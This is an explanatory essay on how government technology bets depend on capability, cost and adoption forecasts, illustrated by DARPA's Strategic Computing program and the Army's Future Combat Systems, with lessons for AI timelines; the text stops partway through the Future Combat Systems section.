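# How government technology bets went wrong and what that implies for AI capability forecasts

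## What a technology bet is and where the forecast enters

A technology bet is a commitment of public money, law or military planning that succeeds only if a technology reaches a certain performance by a certain time. The US Army made one in 1943 when it funded ENIAC, an untested design for a room-sized computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, because it needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. ENIAC became the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) quotes a former NASA research manager, who explains that governments end up taking this kind of risk because private investors will pay to learn whether a product sells but are much less willing to pay to learn whether the technology works at all.

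Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more important, because the value of many AI policies depends on how soon AI systems reach a given ability. Every technology bet includes at least one forecast, and usually several.

### The forecasts inside a bet

A hypothetical navy clears its harbors with crewed minehunting ships. In 2030 its country passes a law to scrap the ships by 2036 and replace them with forty small robot submarines that find mines on their own. Nobody has built such a submarine yet. The planners assume that by 2036 it will find nine in ten mines and cost $5 million, that harbor commanders will use it, and that the country's enemies will still lay the same kinds of mines they lay today.

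Any one of these assumptions can fail while the rest hold. The submarines may arrive on time and on budget but find only six mines in ten. They may find nine in ten, but not until 2042, six years after the ships were scrapped. They may work as planned but cost $20 million each, so the navy can afford only ten. Commanders may distrust them and keep sending divers, leaving working submarines in a warehouse. Or all of this may go well, but the enemy may switch to mines that bury themselves in mud, where the sonar cannot pick them out.

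A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and when. An adoption forecast predicts how widely and how soon people will use a technology that works. The navy's plan rests on both, and on forecasts of cost and of what rivals will do. It helps to keep these forecasts separate because one can be wrong when another is right. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) compares forecasts with results for transport projects, where the technology is mostly old and the main uncertainties are cost and use. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, after inflation, and drew 51.4% fewer passengers. Road projects cost 20.4% more than forecast, and their traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average, though half the traffic forecasts were off by more than 20% in one direction or the other.

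The navy is exposed because it scrapped its ships before the submarines worked. If it had waited, a six-year delay would have been a disappointing research project, but without the ships, the delay leaves the harbors undefended.

### Technology readiness

To judge whether 2036 is plausible, the planners need to know how far along the submarine is. Engineers usually measure this with a technology readiness level (TRL) from 1 to 9. NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and its formal version dates from 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The middle column below condenses the definitions of the Department of Defense (2010), and the right-hand column applies them to the invented submarine.

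| TRL | What someone has shown | The submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | Physicists describe how sound echoes off metal under water |
| 2 | A possible application | An engineer sketches a sonar that interprets its own echoes |
| 3 | The key functions, separately | Sonar and recognition software each pass bench tests |
| 4 | Basic parts working together in a laboratory | Wired together, they find a dummy mine in a clean tank |
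| 5 | Better parts in a simulated environment | They find it in a tank with silt and noise |
| 6 | A prototype in a relevant environment | A test submarine finds dummies in a mock harbor |
| 7 | A near-final prototype in an operational environment | It finds them in a real harbor, in winter, among passing ships |
| 8 | The final system, through qualification tests | The production model passes the navy's trials |
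| 9 | The final system, in real missions | It clears live mines |

A readiness level records what someone has demonstrated but does not estimate how long the next level will take. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its manual on readiness assessments, the *TRA Guide* (2020), warns that an assessment does not measure whether a project can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

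Many projects fail between levels 4 and 7, a stretch that engineers and officials call the "valley of death". The National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) gives it the same nominal boundaries. Researchers choose the conditions up to level 4, then gradually lose that choice. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) explains that a technology at level 5 works in a laboratory but lacks the physical form and fit of the finished product. At level 7 it needs the form, fit and function, all in a realistic setting. The submarine's sonar now has to fit into a narrow hull and share a battery with motors whose noise masks the echoes. A bigger battery requires a bigger hull, which requires bigger motors. These problems do not appear in bench tests, so a laboratory success is weak evidence of how long they will take to solve. At level 6, by GAO's account, a technology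 also moves from science funding to ordinary engineering development, where the large costs begin.

GAO therefore advises agencies to start product development only with technologies at level 6 or above, and preferably at 7. Its evidence is suggestive, but four products that its auditors selected cannot prove much. The Comanche helicopter program began with five important technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost then grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%, though GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also hurt the program. An anti-armor munition that started at levels 2 and 3 ran 88% over cost and 62% over schedule. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at level 6 and a Jaguar car with new controls at level 8 had no overruns.

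Newer figures show the same pattern. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers a fast-track route on which the Pentagon aims to prototype or field a weapon within five years. Of 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology when they entered, which for most systems means level 6 or lower. GAO also tracked the technology of eight programs still on the route, and in seven it remained immature. The F-15EX fighter entered at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is an update of an airplane that has flown since the 1970s, so this is partly a comparison between modest and ambitious projects.

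Reaching level 9 also doesn't show that a factory can make the technology in quantity or that anyone will buy it. The Department of Defense built a separate scale for the first question, manufacturing readiness levels, and the Department of Energy built one for the second, adoption readiness levels. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that many young defense firms now reach production but far fewer win a settled place in the military's long-term plans, a gap it calls a "second valley of death" (CNAS 2026).

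### Ways of placing the bet

Under technology push, a government funds a broad research base and sees what it yields. For the navy, that would have meant grants for sonar, batteries and pattern recognition with no submarine in the plan. Under demand pull, a government funds work towards a named application. ENIAC was a case of pull, since the Army wanted it for calculating firing tables. Federal purchases of early transistors and integrated circuits also worked as pull. Haddad writes that the government, as the dominant customer, drove manufacturers to make the parts cheaper and more reliable. ARPANET, the government research network that became the internet, was closer to push. A push program can survive bad guesses about how its research will be used, but the sponsor of a pull program names the application in advance, and often a deadline.

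Suppose next that the navy, short of time, orders its forty hulls in 2032 while the sonar is still at level 4. This is concurrency, which means starting to design, build or buy a system before anyone has proven the technologies it needs. In an audit of the F-22 fighter, GAO (1995) listed the usual reasons for it: to deliver sooner or meet an urgent need, to avoid obsolescence and to keep a skilled workforce employed. The navy saves years if the sonar works, but if the sonar needs a wider hull, all forty will be too narrow.

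Auditors saw something similar at the US Missile Defense Agency, which found a design problem in a new interceptor while production was under way. The cost of the flight tests to confirm that it worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012). GAO considers some concurrency understandable but objects to large amounts of it, partly because a running production line creates pressure to keep it running. In March 2013, for example, the agency obtained permission to order components for the next batch of another interceptor before its third flight test, so as not to disrupt the line. GAO had urged it to complete three flight tests before committing to further production.

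Governments seldom hold one bet at a time. A portfolio is the set of bets held together, and judging it means estimating how likely they are to fail for the same reason. Say the navy also funds a towed sonar and a minehunting helicopter, and each of the three projects has an even chance of success. If the chances are independent, all three fail one time in eight. If all three depend on the same recognition software, and only the software is in doubt, all three fail one time in two, even though each project's own odds are the same as before.

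### Reference classes

When planners estimate how long a submarine will take to build, they tend to start from its tasks, staff and likely snags. The alternative is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past projects whose results provide the starting estimate for the new one. In Flyvbjerg's method, the forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project within that distribution.

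He illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed it would take 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this all along but had not used it. The team went ahead anyway and took eight years.

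*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the direct comparisons it describes favor the method, including tests on 420 completed building projects in Turkey. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, possibly because forecasts there were already good. Critics argue that overruns are due more to complexity and honest error than to systematic optimism, and that adjusting an estimate using the record of similar projects doesn't address the causes of the overrun.

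Flyvbjerg concedes that the first step, choosing a suitable reference class, is harder when there are few precedents, as with a new technology, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. One planner could class the submarine with ships, another with robots and a third with large software projects. They would get different answers, and the method includes no way to decide which is right.

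### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until its author says what outcome would make it true. The claim that robot submarines will transform minehunting is too vague to check, so a forecaster could instead predict that a robot submarine will find nine out of ten dummy mines in navy trials by the end of 2036.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is most informative as a set of probabilities, such as a 20% chance by 2034, 50% by 2037 and 80% by 2042. A single date can be scored only by how many years early or late it turns out to be, and it does not show how surprised the forecaster would be if AI reached that level in 2040.

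Probabilities also make it possible to check whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the events they rate 70% likely should happen. The check needs many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Even with ten independent events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each a 70% chance will see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time.

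A common summary measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, uses the example of a prediction that the number of vaccine doses given would reach 100 million, which it did. A forecaster who had put the chance at 90% scores 0.01, and one who had said 60% would score 0.16.

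The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates likely successes from likely failures, which calibration does not measure. If ten of twenty programs succeed, a forecaster who gave each of them 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between the programs. A forecaster who gave 80% to ten programs, of which eight succeeded, and 20% to the other ten, of which two succeeded, is just as well calibrated and scores a better 0.16.

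Long-range technology forecasts can pass tests of this kind. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) assesses predictions that various authors made in the 1990s about 2020, and rates their accuracy as "respectably high". However, forecasts at this range appear mainly in the open literature, and an office asking for a budget may forecast differently.

Few government technology bets leave enough of a record to compare the forecast with the outcome, even roughly. These five American bets do, because each has a public commitment, a written forecast and a documented outcome. They are Strategic Computing, a 1983 plan for machine intelligence; Future Combat Systems, the Army's attempt at a networked brigade; the federal effort in additive manufacturing (3D printing); the legal mandate for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from inedible plant matter; and Operation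 Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine program. The first four disappointed and the last succeeded, but this ratio results from the choice of cases and doesn't show how often such bets fail.

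## Strategic Computing: DARPA's ten-year plan for machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, published a ten-year plan to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason about what to do next. DARPA expected advances in chips, computers and AI software to arrive on schedule and planned three new military systems that would use them. It spent slightly more than $1 billion on the program, called Strategic Computing, before closing it in June 1993. Several parts worked, but together they did not produce the machine intelligence that DARPA set out to build. The most detailed history is *Strategic Computing* by Roland and Shiman (2002), which DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding.

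### Push, pull and the fear of Japan

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computer science office and had helped design the ARPANET. Kahn thought that three fields were ready for fast progress: microchips, parallel computers (machines in which many processors share the work) and AI. He also thought that American universities had researchers to spare because their funding had been cut in the 1970s. In September 1982 he drafted a six-year program costing between $648 million and $730 million.

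Kahn asked for so much because of Japan. The Japanese government had just launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, with machine translation as a main aim. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips in only a decade. Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the official threat, but Roland and Shiman report that many members of Congress still found Japan more alarming.

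The threat from Japan did not materialize. Japan's trade ministry wanted machines that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical deductions a second, and its engineers did build fast prototypes. But ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and when the project ended in 1992 the ministry offered its software to anyone for free. The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing a share of the credit, along with Microsoft, the chip manufacturers and other federal programs. They add that some of the program's supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start. DARPA had based its bet partly on a forecast of what Japan would achieve, and that forecast was also too high.

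Kahn proposed a technology push, in which DARPA would fund chips, computers and AI broadly and see which applications became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the idea but did not think Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted demand pull, with named military systems, target dates and milestones. When asked for such specifics, Kahn liked to reply that Lewis and Clark could not have described the American West before exploring it.

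Cooper's position also had merit. According to a history of the program by the Good Science Project, a research-policy group, he knew DARPA's work was uncertain but thought he needed this kind of pitch to get a bigger computing budget. Salisbury (2020) writes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones.

In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a newly hired computer scientist, to rewrite the plan. Her version centered on three applications: a self-driving scout called the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, a kind of computerized crew member called the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, and a battle management system to help Navy commanders plan. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" but agreed to supply the time lines Cooper wanted, on the condition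 that the document name no author.

### Where the dates came from

Kahn asked specialists around the country where their fields might be in five or ten years if the work were funded, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. DARPA already funded most of them. They may well have been sincere, but they were in effect forecasting the results of their own future grants, and a cautious answer could have cost them money. It would have been better to ask for odds as well as dates, and to start from the record of earlier AI forecasts, which was poor. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none was by 1983.

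Some of the optimism came from DARPA itself. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the land vehicle there, helped poll experienced vision researchers about a reasonable schedule and found their answers too cautious. By his own account, he "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. The researchers protested, and Kelly settled for a compromise that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

DARPA put the results on linked time lines running from 1984 to 1993 and cautioned readers not to treat them as a closed schedule. In a July 1983 draft, it had conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman think this was the central flaw. An advance is hardly a breakthrough if a manager can predict when it will come and what it will look like, but engineers can't design a vehicle around an advance that nobody can predict.

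### The forecasts and the results

Much of the plan depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if fuel pressure drops while the pump is running, suspect a stuck valve". A rule "fires" when the facts match its conditions. DARPA forecast a land vehicle that could cover 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, planning its own route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it saw. The planners estimated that this would take 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 firings a second, so the vehicle would need about three times as many rules and 70 to 140 times the speed.

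Its vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million. The computers had to fit within 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

The table compares the main forecasts with the results. The figures come from Roland and Shiman, except for the speed of the 1988 cockpit demonstration, which comes from the Good Science Project.

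| Part of the program | Forecast in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h at best on a road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Expert systems running at five times real time by 1993 | One sixth of real time in 1988; never in service |
| Battle management | An expert system of some 20,000 rules for naval planning | Two useful planning systems for the Navy |
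| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office | 10,000 words by the end of the program |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993 | Separate programs for separate road conditions |
| General-purpose expert systems | 30,000 rules firing at 12,000 a second | None; each application needed its own |
| Parallel machines | 1 billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992 | 2 to 10 billion by 1988 |

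The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about nine feet wide. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about the speed of a slow walk. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes sent it across open ground, around gullies and bushes, on a route that its own software had planned, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. By November it averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. The vehicle met DARPA's targets for its demonstrations, but those were far below the target in the 1983 plan.

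Poor computer vision held back the program's autonomous land vehicle. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the road and sunlight glinting off pebbles in the tarmac all confused the software. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but failed on curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. DARPA dropped the vehicle's milestones at the end of 1987 and cancelled it in April 1988. The Army, which had no requirement for a robot scout, had shown little interest in it.

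The Pilot's Associate came closer. In March 1988 Lockheed's version, running in a simulated cockpit, dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Good Science Project argues that the project was not behind schedule, because much of the software was running on slower machines and the planners expected faster parallel computers by about 1990. This argument seems fair, since computers did improve about as quickly as the planners had hoped.

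According to the Good Science Project, the Air Force was so pleased with the demonstration that it asked for a system it could put into aircraft within three years. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the shift to a deployable system, under political pressure to show products. Either way, the engineers dropped riskier designs for conservative ones. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an unqualified success, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

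Battle management went better, probably in part because of how the Navy ran it. The developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters in Hawaii, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and revised the software as officers tried it out. By 1987 a program called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them, was doing in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. The task was also narrower than driving across a desert. The inputs were reports and tables, and an officer checked the output.

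Speech recognition met or beat its targets under Strategic Computing, which was a surprise because DARPA had withdrawn all support from it in 1976 when progress seemed too slow. Faster computers helped, as did statistical methods that estimate which words are likely to follow one another. Software for understanding written English did about as well. Vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, disappointed the most. The forecasters were too early about some fields and also misjudged which would advance fastest, and DARPA had built its plan around the fields they favored.

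DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert-system "shell", a program that could reason about any subject once someone had loaded the relevant knowledge. It hired two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Each developed useful pieces, such as ways to reason with uncertain facts or to explain a conclusion, but neither could get them to work together in one product. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that such technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

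The hardware forecasts held up best, though not uniformly. The Connection Machine, built by a start-up called Thinking Machines, passed the 1992 target about four years early. Kahn's draft of May 1983 had also forecast a trillion operations a second for signal processing by 1990, and in 1991 DARPA was still aiming to build a general-purpose machine of that speed by 1996. A worse problem was that most AI programs of the time worked through long chains of deduction one step at a time, and nobody knew how to divide such work among thousands of processors. As a result, the faster machines did little for the software they were supposed to help.

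### Why scheduled breakthroughs fail together

The land vehicle needed five advances at once: faster chips, a parallel computer small enough to carry, vision software, an expert system that could plan, and the engineering to combine them in one working vehicle. If each had an 80% chance of arriving on time, independent of the others, the chance of all five arriving on time would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A manager could judge every item likely to succeed and still have a plan that would probably fail. For the whole vehicle to have an 80% chance, each item would need about 96%. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and it looks generous for vision.

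If the five advances tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, the chance of getting all of them is higher than 33%, though it cannot exceed 80%. By contrast, a shared weakness hurt the navy's chances with its three minehunting projects, because it needed only one of them to work.

One remedy is to fund two attempts at each advance. If the attempts are independent, each advance then has a 96% chance of success and the full set has about 82%. DARPA hired two companies to build the general-purpose expert system, but both encoded human knowledge by hand and ran into the same difficulty, so the second contract did little to reduce the risk of failure. Variety also made results harder to combine. The dozen or so groups working on vision used different hardware, programming languages and conventions, and Carnegie Mellon University, which had the job of combining their work, eventually decided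 that it was easier to write the software itself.

The schedule made this worse because Cooper's approach required concurrency, with the applications starting at about the same time as the research they depended on. The land vehicle gave its first demonstration in May 1985, three months before two of the groups developing vision methods for it had contracts. Martin Marietta therefore bought most of the vehicle's components off the shelf. Demonstrations then came so often that the engineers had little time to try anything new. They ran more than 400 tests in two months before one demonstration. Cooper had expected the vehicle to advance research, but Roland and Shiman conclude that it stifled research and used up money that might have done more elsewhere.

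Salisbury notes that some observers at the time worried about the program's dependence on scheduled breakthroughs, because one early lapse could spread through all the connected technologies. In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his co-authors blamed the plan on "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a habit of exaggeration in scientific proposals.

The arithmetic does exaggerate the damage in one respect, because it assumes that if one component fails, the others are worthless. A speech recognizer is useful even without a robot scout to put it in. Linking the forecasts mainly doomed the systems at the top of the plan, which Cooper had used to sell it.

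### Budget cuts and a change of name

All the parts of the program also depended on the same budget. In late 1985 Congress reduced military research funding, and President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic cuts across the government. The DARPA office that ran most of Strategic Computing had its share of the program's 1986 money cut from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Funding for work on parallel machines fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million that year, and some of the application teams never got the computers they expected. Funding for the whole program peaked at $132 million in 1988, short of the $150 million a year that DARPA had planned.

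The cuts certainly slowed the program, and some insiders think they explain why it achieved so little, but results did not closely follow funding. Funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, and the general-purpose version still failed. Work on parallel machines took some of the deepest cuts and produced some of the best results. More money might have put a better computer on the land vehicle, but it probably would not have produced the vision software.

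DARPA never announced that the program had failed. It published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel machines, drafted a plan for a second phase that made "machine intelligence" part of "software" rather than a separate area. DARPA did not release that plan. In March 1990 the agency's director, Craig Fields, testified to Congress about the budget without mentioning Strategic Computing by name.

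By then officials were promoting a new federal program called High Performance Computing, which took over the parallel machines and dropped the goal of machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman argue that officials collected its "grand challenges", a set of demanding scientific problems, to fit the machines Squires already had. DARPA also reused the old program's emblem, a pyramid diagram. Strategic Computing's accounts closed on June 30, 1993, with little notice.

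Nobody in government worked out what the billion dollars had bought. GAO noticed the switch of programs in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an accounting. The history DARPA commissioned in 1992 might have provided one, but a new office director decided to cancel it, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. Duke University covered the lost funding. Roland, one of the historians, had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to learn what the program had cost. Officials believed they already knew the story and could not see why anyone wanted the files, and the historians did not think DARPA was hiding anything.

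### What the money bought

Roland and Shiman criticize the plan but judge that the program "probably spent its funding as effectively as any government research program" and more effectively than most. Besides the speech, language and hardware results, DARPA helped pay for MOSIS, a service that let university researchers design their own chips and have them made. By the fall of 1988 the agency estimated that it had helped produce 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science.

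Roland and Shiman repeat, without figures, a claim that DART, a logistics program that planned the loading of military transport, contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. This is possible, since moving an army to the Gulf was a huge job and small improvements in loading would have been worth a lot. But DART's value depends on how well planners would have managed without it. Roland and Shiman's verdict on the spending is an informed opinion, but it also lacks a systematic comparison to support it.

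Salisbury is less forgiving. She accepts that speech recognition and language software reached both military and commercial users, but thinks these gains were small compared with the cost and the original goals. The two views are compatible. Strategic Computing produced a reasonable mix of successes and failures for a research program, and DARPA veterans would expect no more, since by some estimates about 85% of the agency's projects fail. But it did not deliver machine intelligence by 1993. The country lost money and time, but unlike the imaginary navy, the program left no gap in its defenses, because the Army had kept its human scouts instead of counting on a robot to replace them.

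### Whether it caused the AI winter

An "AI winter", the field's term for a period when funding and interest collapse, began in the late 1980s. The order of events does not support the idea that the failure of DARPA's largest program caused it, even though DARPA was the main funder of American AI research.

Roland and Shiman trace the loss of confidence in AI to the commercial market and treat DARPA as one of the places it reached. In the early 1980s companies had rushed to buy expert systems, and investors had backed dozens of start-ups. Then the market for LISP machines, which were computers built specially to run AI programs, collapsed as ordinary workstations overtook them. The start-ups also failed to deliver products as quickly as their investors expected. The loss of confidence reached DARPA in 1987, when Strategic Computing was about to have its best-funded year and the agency had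 admitted no failure that could have caused alarm.

DARPA did worsen the AI winter. In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was ready for large investments, took over its computing office. He toured the laboratories and asked researchers to justify their grants. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. DARPA had also helped raise the expectations that the market then failed to meet, and two of the struggling start-ups were its contractors.

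Strategic Computing and the AI industry had both bet on hand-written rules, which worked well in narrow subjects but did not scale to broad ones. A general-purpose expert system from the program might have kept the AI winter short, but canceling the program in 1985 would probably not have prevented it. The winter was also only partial. Craig Fields restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991, and in 1994 the Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million.

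### Wrong in kind or only in date

Much of what DARPA wanted exists in 2026. Phones can transcribe unfamiliar speakers on noisy streets, driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, and a single AI model can answer questions about medicine, write software and plan a trip. But these successes don't show that DARPA was wrong only about the timing.

The delay for the land vehicle was not very long. In October 2005, twelve years after Strategic Computing closed, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in DARPA's Grand Challenge race. The winner, from Stanford University, averaged about 30 km/h. The course was about four times as long as the one in the 1983 plan, but the task was easier in one respect because the organizers had supplied the route in advance.

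Yet the methods that succeeded were mostly not the ones in the plan. The Stanford team used machine learning to help its car judge which ground was safe. Today's speech recognition, vision and language software relies on neural networks, which learn patterns from huge numbers of examples. DARPA's planners had placed hand-written expert systems just below the top of their pyramid and given neural networks little weight. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon later used neural networks in a successor to the land vehicle that reached 62 miles an hour on a highway. Schwartz had argued in 1987 that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow problems and rested on no general principle of intelligence. If he was right, ten more years of writing rules would not have produced a general-purpose system.

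The lower layers of the plan look much better. Kahn believed that machine intelligence would need vastly more computing power and that many processors working in parallel would supply it, and AI now runs on roughly that kind of machine. Neural networks divide easily among thousands of processors, but the programs DARPA planned to run, which relied on long chains of deduction, do not.

A later deadline alone would not have saved the plan, because DARPA would have spent much of the extra time on expert systems. A wider range of methods might have saved it. Schwartz moved the agency some way in that direction when he began to fund neural networks and machine learning while cutting expert systems.

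## Future Combat Systems: the Army's networked brigade, cancelled in 2009

In May 2003 the US Army started to develop the equipment for an entire brigade from scratch. The full design of the program, called Future Combat Systems (FCS), had eight kinds of armored vehicle along with drones, ground robots, missile launchers and sensors, all joined by a wireless network. The Army expected to spend about $90 billion, in 2009 dollars, to equip 15 brigades, roughly a third of its active force, and to have the first battalion ready by December 2010. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the cancellation of the armored vehicles, and no brigade ever received the full set of equipment.

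Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned after-action study. Unlike Strategic Computing, FCS also drew money away from the equipment it was meant to replace. In its 2002 budget, the Army underfunded upgrades to existing forces by about $14 billion, partly to pay for research on the new ones.

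### Information in place of armor

The Army wanted to reach wars quickly, but an M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, so heavy units mostly travel by ship. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, then the Army's chief of staff, set the goal of putting a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. The new vehicles might weigh 50 to 70% less than existing ones and would fit in the C-130, a propeller-driven transport aircraft that can use rough airstrips where big cargo jets cannot land.

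A vehicle under 20 tons cannot carry a tank's armor, so the Army planned to compensate with information. Drones, robots and ground sensors would find the enemy, the network would share the enemy's location with every vehicle, and crews would fire before anyone could fire at them. Planners called this the "quality of firsts," meaning that a unit would see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively.

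The concept grew out of war games in the late 1990s that looked ahead to about 2025. According to RAND, the Army held the games to raise questions but came to treat them as confirmation of the concept. The 96-hour deployment goal had even less support, and several former officials told RAND that nobody had validated it. One recalled that before development began, an Army comparison found that ships could move vehicles small enough to fit in a C-130 from Washington state to Afghanistan significantly faster than aircraft could.

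### Why the vehicle depended on everything else

The vehicle's protection had three layers. The network would help the crew avoid being shot at, small interceptors would destroy incoming rockets, and light armor would stop whatever got past both.

Each layer of protection relied on the others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an enemy has 100 chances to hit a vehicle. If the network lets the crew avoid 90, the interceptors stop eight of the remaining ten, and the armor stops one of the last two, one shot gets through. If the network lets the crew avoid only 50, the same interceptors stop 40 and the same armor stops five of the last ten, so five shots get through. Reducing that to one would require armor that stops nine in ten, which would make the vehicle too heavy for the aircraft.

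None of the layers was ready. The network needed radios from two other programs, whose managers had written their requirements without detailed reference to FCS. One radio could not have worked at the temperatures FCS engineers considered normal inside the vehicles. For several years the managers of the radio programs stopped their engineers from talking to FCS engineers because they worried that their technical problems would become known. By early 2009 the Army had tested the network with 30 radios, while a brigade might need 5,000. This type of network slows down as users join. GAO, which reported these figures in March 2009, concluded that nobody could predict how the full network would perform.

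The interceptors had just passed a test against short-range threats, and the Army had put off demonstrating them against long-range anti-tank missiles until 2011 or 2012. The Army was developing the armor in four versions. The first was good enough only for prototypes, and Army engineers did not expect the second to meet the weight limit. The fourth would not reach readiness level 6 (a prototype tested in a relevant environment) until 2014, a year after the Army planned to decide on production.

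### The C-130 and the 19-ton limit

The Army set the vehicle's flying weight at 19 tons, or 38,000 pounds. Its transport engineers objected early. In June 2002 they calculated that a C-130 wearing its usual combat armor could make an assault landing with at most 36,000 pounds on board, or 34,000 if it carried reserve fuel. In August they pointed out that Army combat vehicles tend to gain weight in service and advised planners to allow for 25%. Even half that growth would cut a C-130's range to 30 nautical miles in perfect conditions, and the full 25% would cut it to zero.

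In September a study by the lead contractor recommended a vehicle weighing 13.7 or 15.2 tons, light enough for a C-130 to carry 1,000 nautical miles. In April 2003, weeks before development began, the transport engineers noted that the contractors' own weight estimates started at 22.5 tons, even with the vehicles partly taken apart.

The Army kept the same aircraft but reduced the required range. A draft requirement in August 2002 specified 750 nautical miles. The January 2003 draft reduced this to 500, and the version approved that spring set the minimum at 250. RAND thinks the experts' doubts may explain these changes.

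Some officials later said they had never meant the requirement literally. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the program from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the vehicle "was never meant to fly inside of a C-130", at least in one piece. By this account, the requirement was a "forcing function", a deliberately hard target meant to push engineers to save weight. The argument has some merit, because a lighter vehicle uses less fuel and can cross more bridges even if it never flies in a C-130.

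But other parts of the Army treated the target as a forecast. All four editions of the plan for how the brigade would fight listed C-130 transport as a key assumption, and some of the intended users insisted for years that they needed it. The choice of aircraft was partly an accident, because the C-130 had stood in for a future heavy-lift helicopter in the war games. The Army dropped long-term funding for that helicopter in October 2002.

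In 2005 Shinseki's successor, General Peter Schoomaker, told the program to pursue 24-ton vehicles. Shinseki's planners had wanted crews to drive off the aircraft ready to fight, but the Army now planned to meet the 19-ton limit for flight by removing parts before loading and refitting them after landing. It then loosened the limits on the refitting, which RAND says undermined the value of the whole idea.

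### A deadline that came before the assessment

The war games were based on the technology being ready by about 2025. When DARPA and the Army agreed to work together in February 2000, they planned about six years of research before a 2006 decision to start full development. Even so, DARPA's director called the program high-risk.

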